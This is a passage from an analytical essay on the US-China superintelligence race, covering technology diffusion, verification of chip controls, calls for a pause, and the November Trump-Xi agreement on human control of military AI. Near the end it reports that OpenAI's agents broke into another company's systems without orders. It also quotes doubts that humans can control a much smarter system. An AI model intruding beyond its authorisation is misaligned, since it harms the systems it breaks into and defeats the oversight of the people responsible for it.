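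The leader also has to be willing to use its lead to slow down. Qian interviewed people in Washington and found no agreement on how large a lead would be enough, and a government that never feels far enough ahead will never slow down. Bessent told CNBC in November, "We must stay ahead." Rivals also cannot tell whether the leader wants a two-year lead for safety or for conquest, and they have those two years in which to attack.

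### A contest with no finish line

Aschenbrenner, Katzke and Hendrycks all assume that someone can win, but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters so much. The Internet Governance Project summarises his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, as arguing that wealth and power go to the nations that use a new technology throughout their economies, regardless of who invented it.

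China's policy fits this view fairly well. According to the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, the government's "AI Plus" initiative aims to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and public offices. Cheap models that are seven months old may work perfectly well in a factory. Chinese developers are also short of the chips and money needed to race to the frontier. Alibaba, one of the largest, plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year.

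If Ding is right, an exclusive singularity would be close to self-defeating, because a state or firm that kept its best AI to itself would give up the wide use that makes a technology valuable. Rivals would also have less reason to sabotage each other, because no single date would decide the outcome.

But Ding's evidence comes from technologies that people had to learn to use. Firms, for example, needed decades to rearrange their factories around electric motors. A superintelligent system might plan such changes and train the staff itself. The main delay would then be the supply of machines. In cyber conflict, the system might not need the wider economy. Ding's account is therefore a good guide to competition over the AI of 2026, but a less certain one for superintelligence. Davidson's calculations suggest that adoption would still matter, because the leader in his scenario has to fill a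 country with robots before it outgrows the rest.

### Agreeing to slow down

States could also avoid the race by agreement. In a joint project modelled on Intelsat, each member would have its own engineers inside and so would know how far the work had got. Members would then have much less reason to sabotage the project, but countries outside it would know no more than before.

Rivals who didn't want to share a project could limit their separate ones. Each would need a way to check that the others were complying, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* shows that this is still far off. The American export controls already depend on officials being able to find out how buyers use their chips, detect chips that pass through third countries, and stop banned companies from renting equivalent computing power, but the controls don't provide the means to do any of this. The November rule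 relies on data centres' records of their customers. Those records may be enough to check a Malaysian company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but they wouldn't convince a nuclear power that its main rival was complying.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend chips that report their own location as a measure against smuggling. Such chips would also help to count the hardware in each country. To verify a treaty, states would also need to know what the chips were doing, and above all whether they were training a new model. These checks work by raising p in the table above. They need only be good enough to convince each side that the other is probably keeping its word.

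Calls to slow down grew through the autumn of 2026, some from inside the industry. On 22 November Wang published an essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as saying it was "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of a system a thousand times smarter than themselves. He wanted researchers to leave what he called the default path. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and went further, calling for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence.

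Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. After his November meeting with Xi, he said he was open to reasonable rules as long as they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. The kind of pause Ansari wants would almost certainly destroy that much.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China had agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said shortly before the two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen that the dialogue would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for the two sides to warn each other of serious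 incidents.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

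The leaders discussed AI in November, but press accounts of the summit describe no separate session of the dialogue. VOA found that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, so it is unclear what counts as a major action or how either side would check.

The agreement also doesn't restrict the competition for the lead. Bessent called that competition and military control very different matters, and the United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met. An incident channel could still make sabotage over a misunderstanding less likely. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, Washington could tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered the intrusion before Beijing took it for an attack. But a human commander could order an attack on a rival's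 data centre without violating anything that Trump and Xi are said to have agreed.
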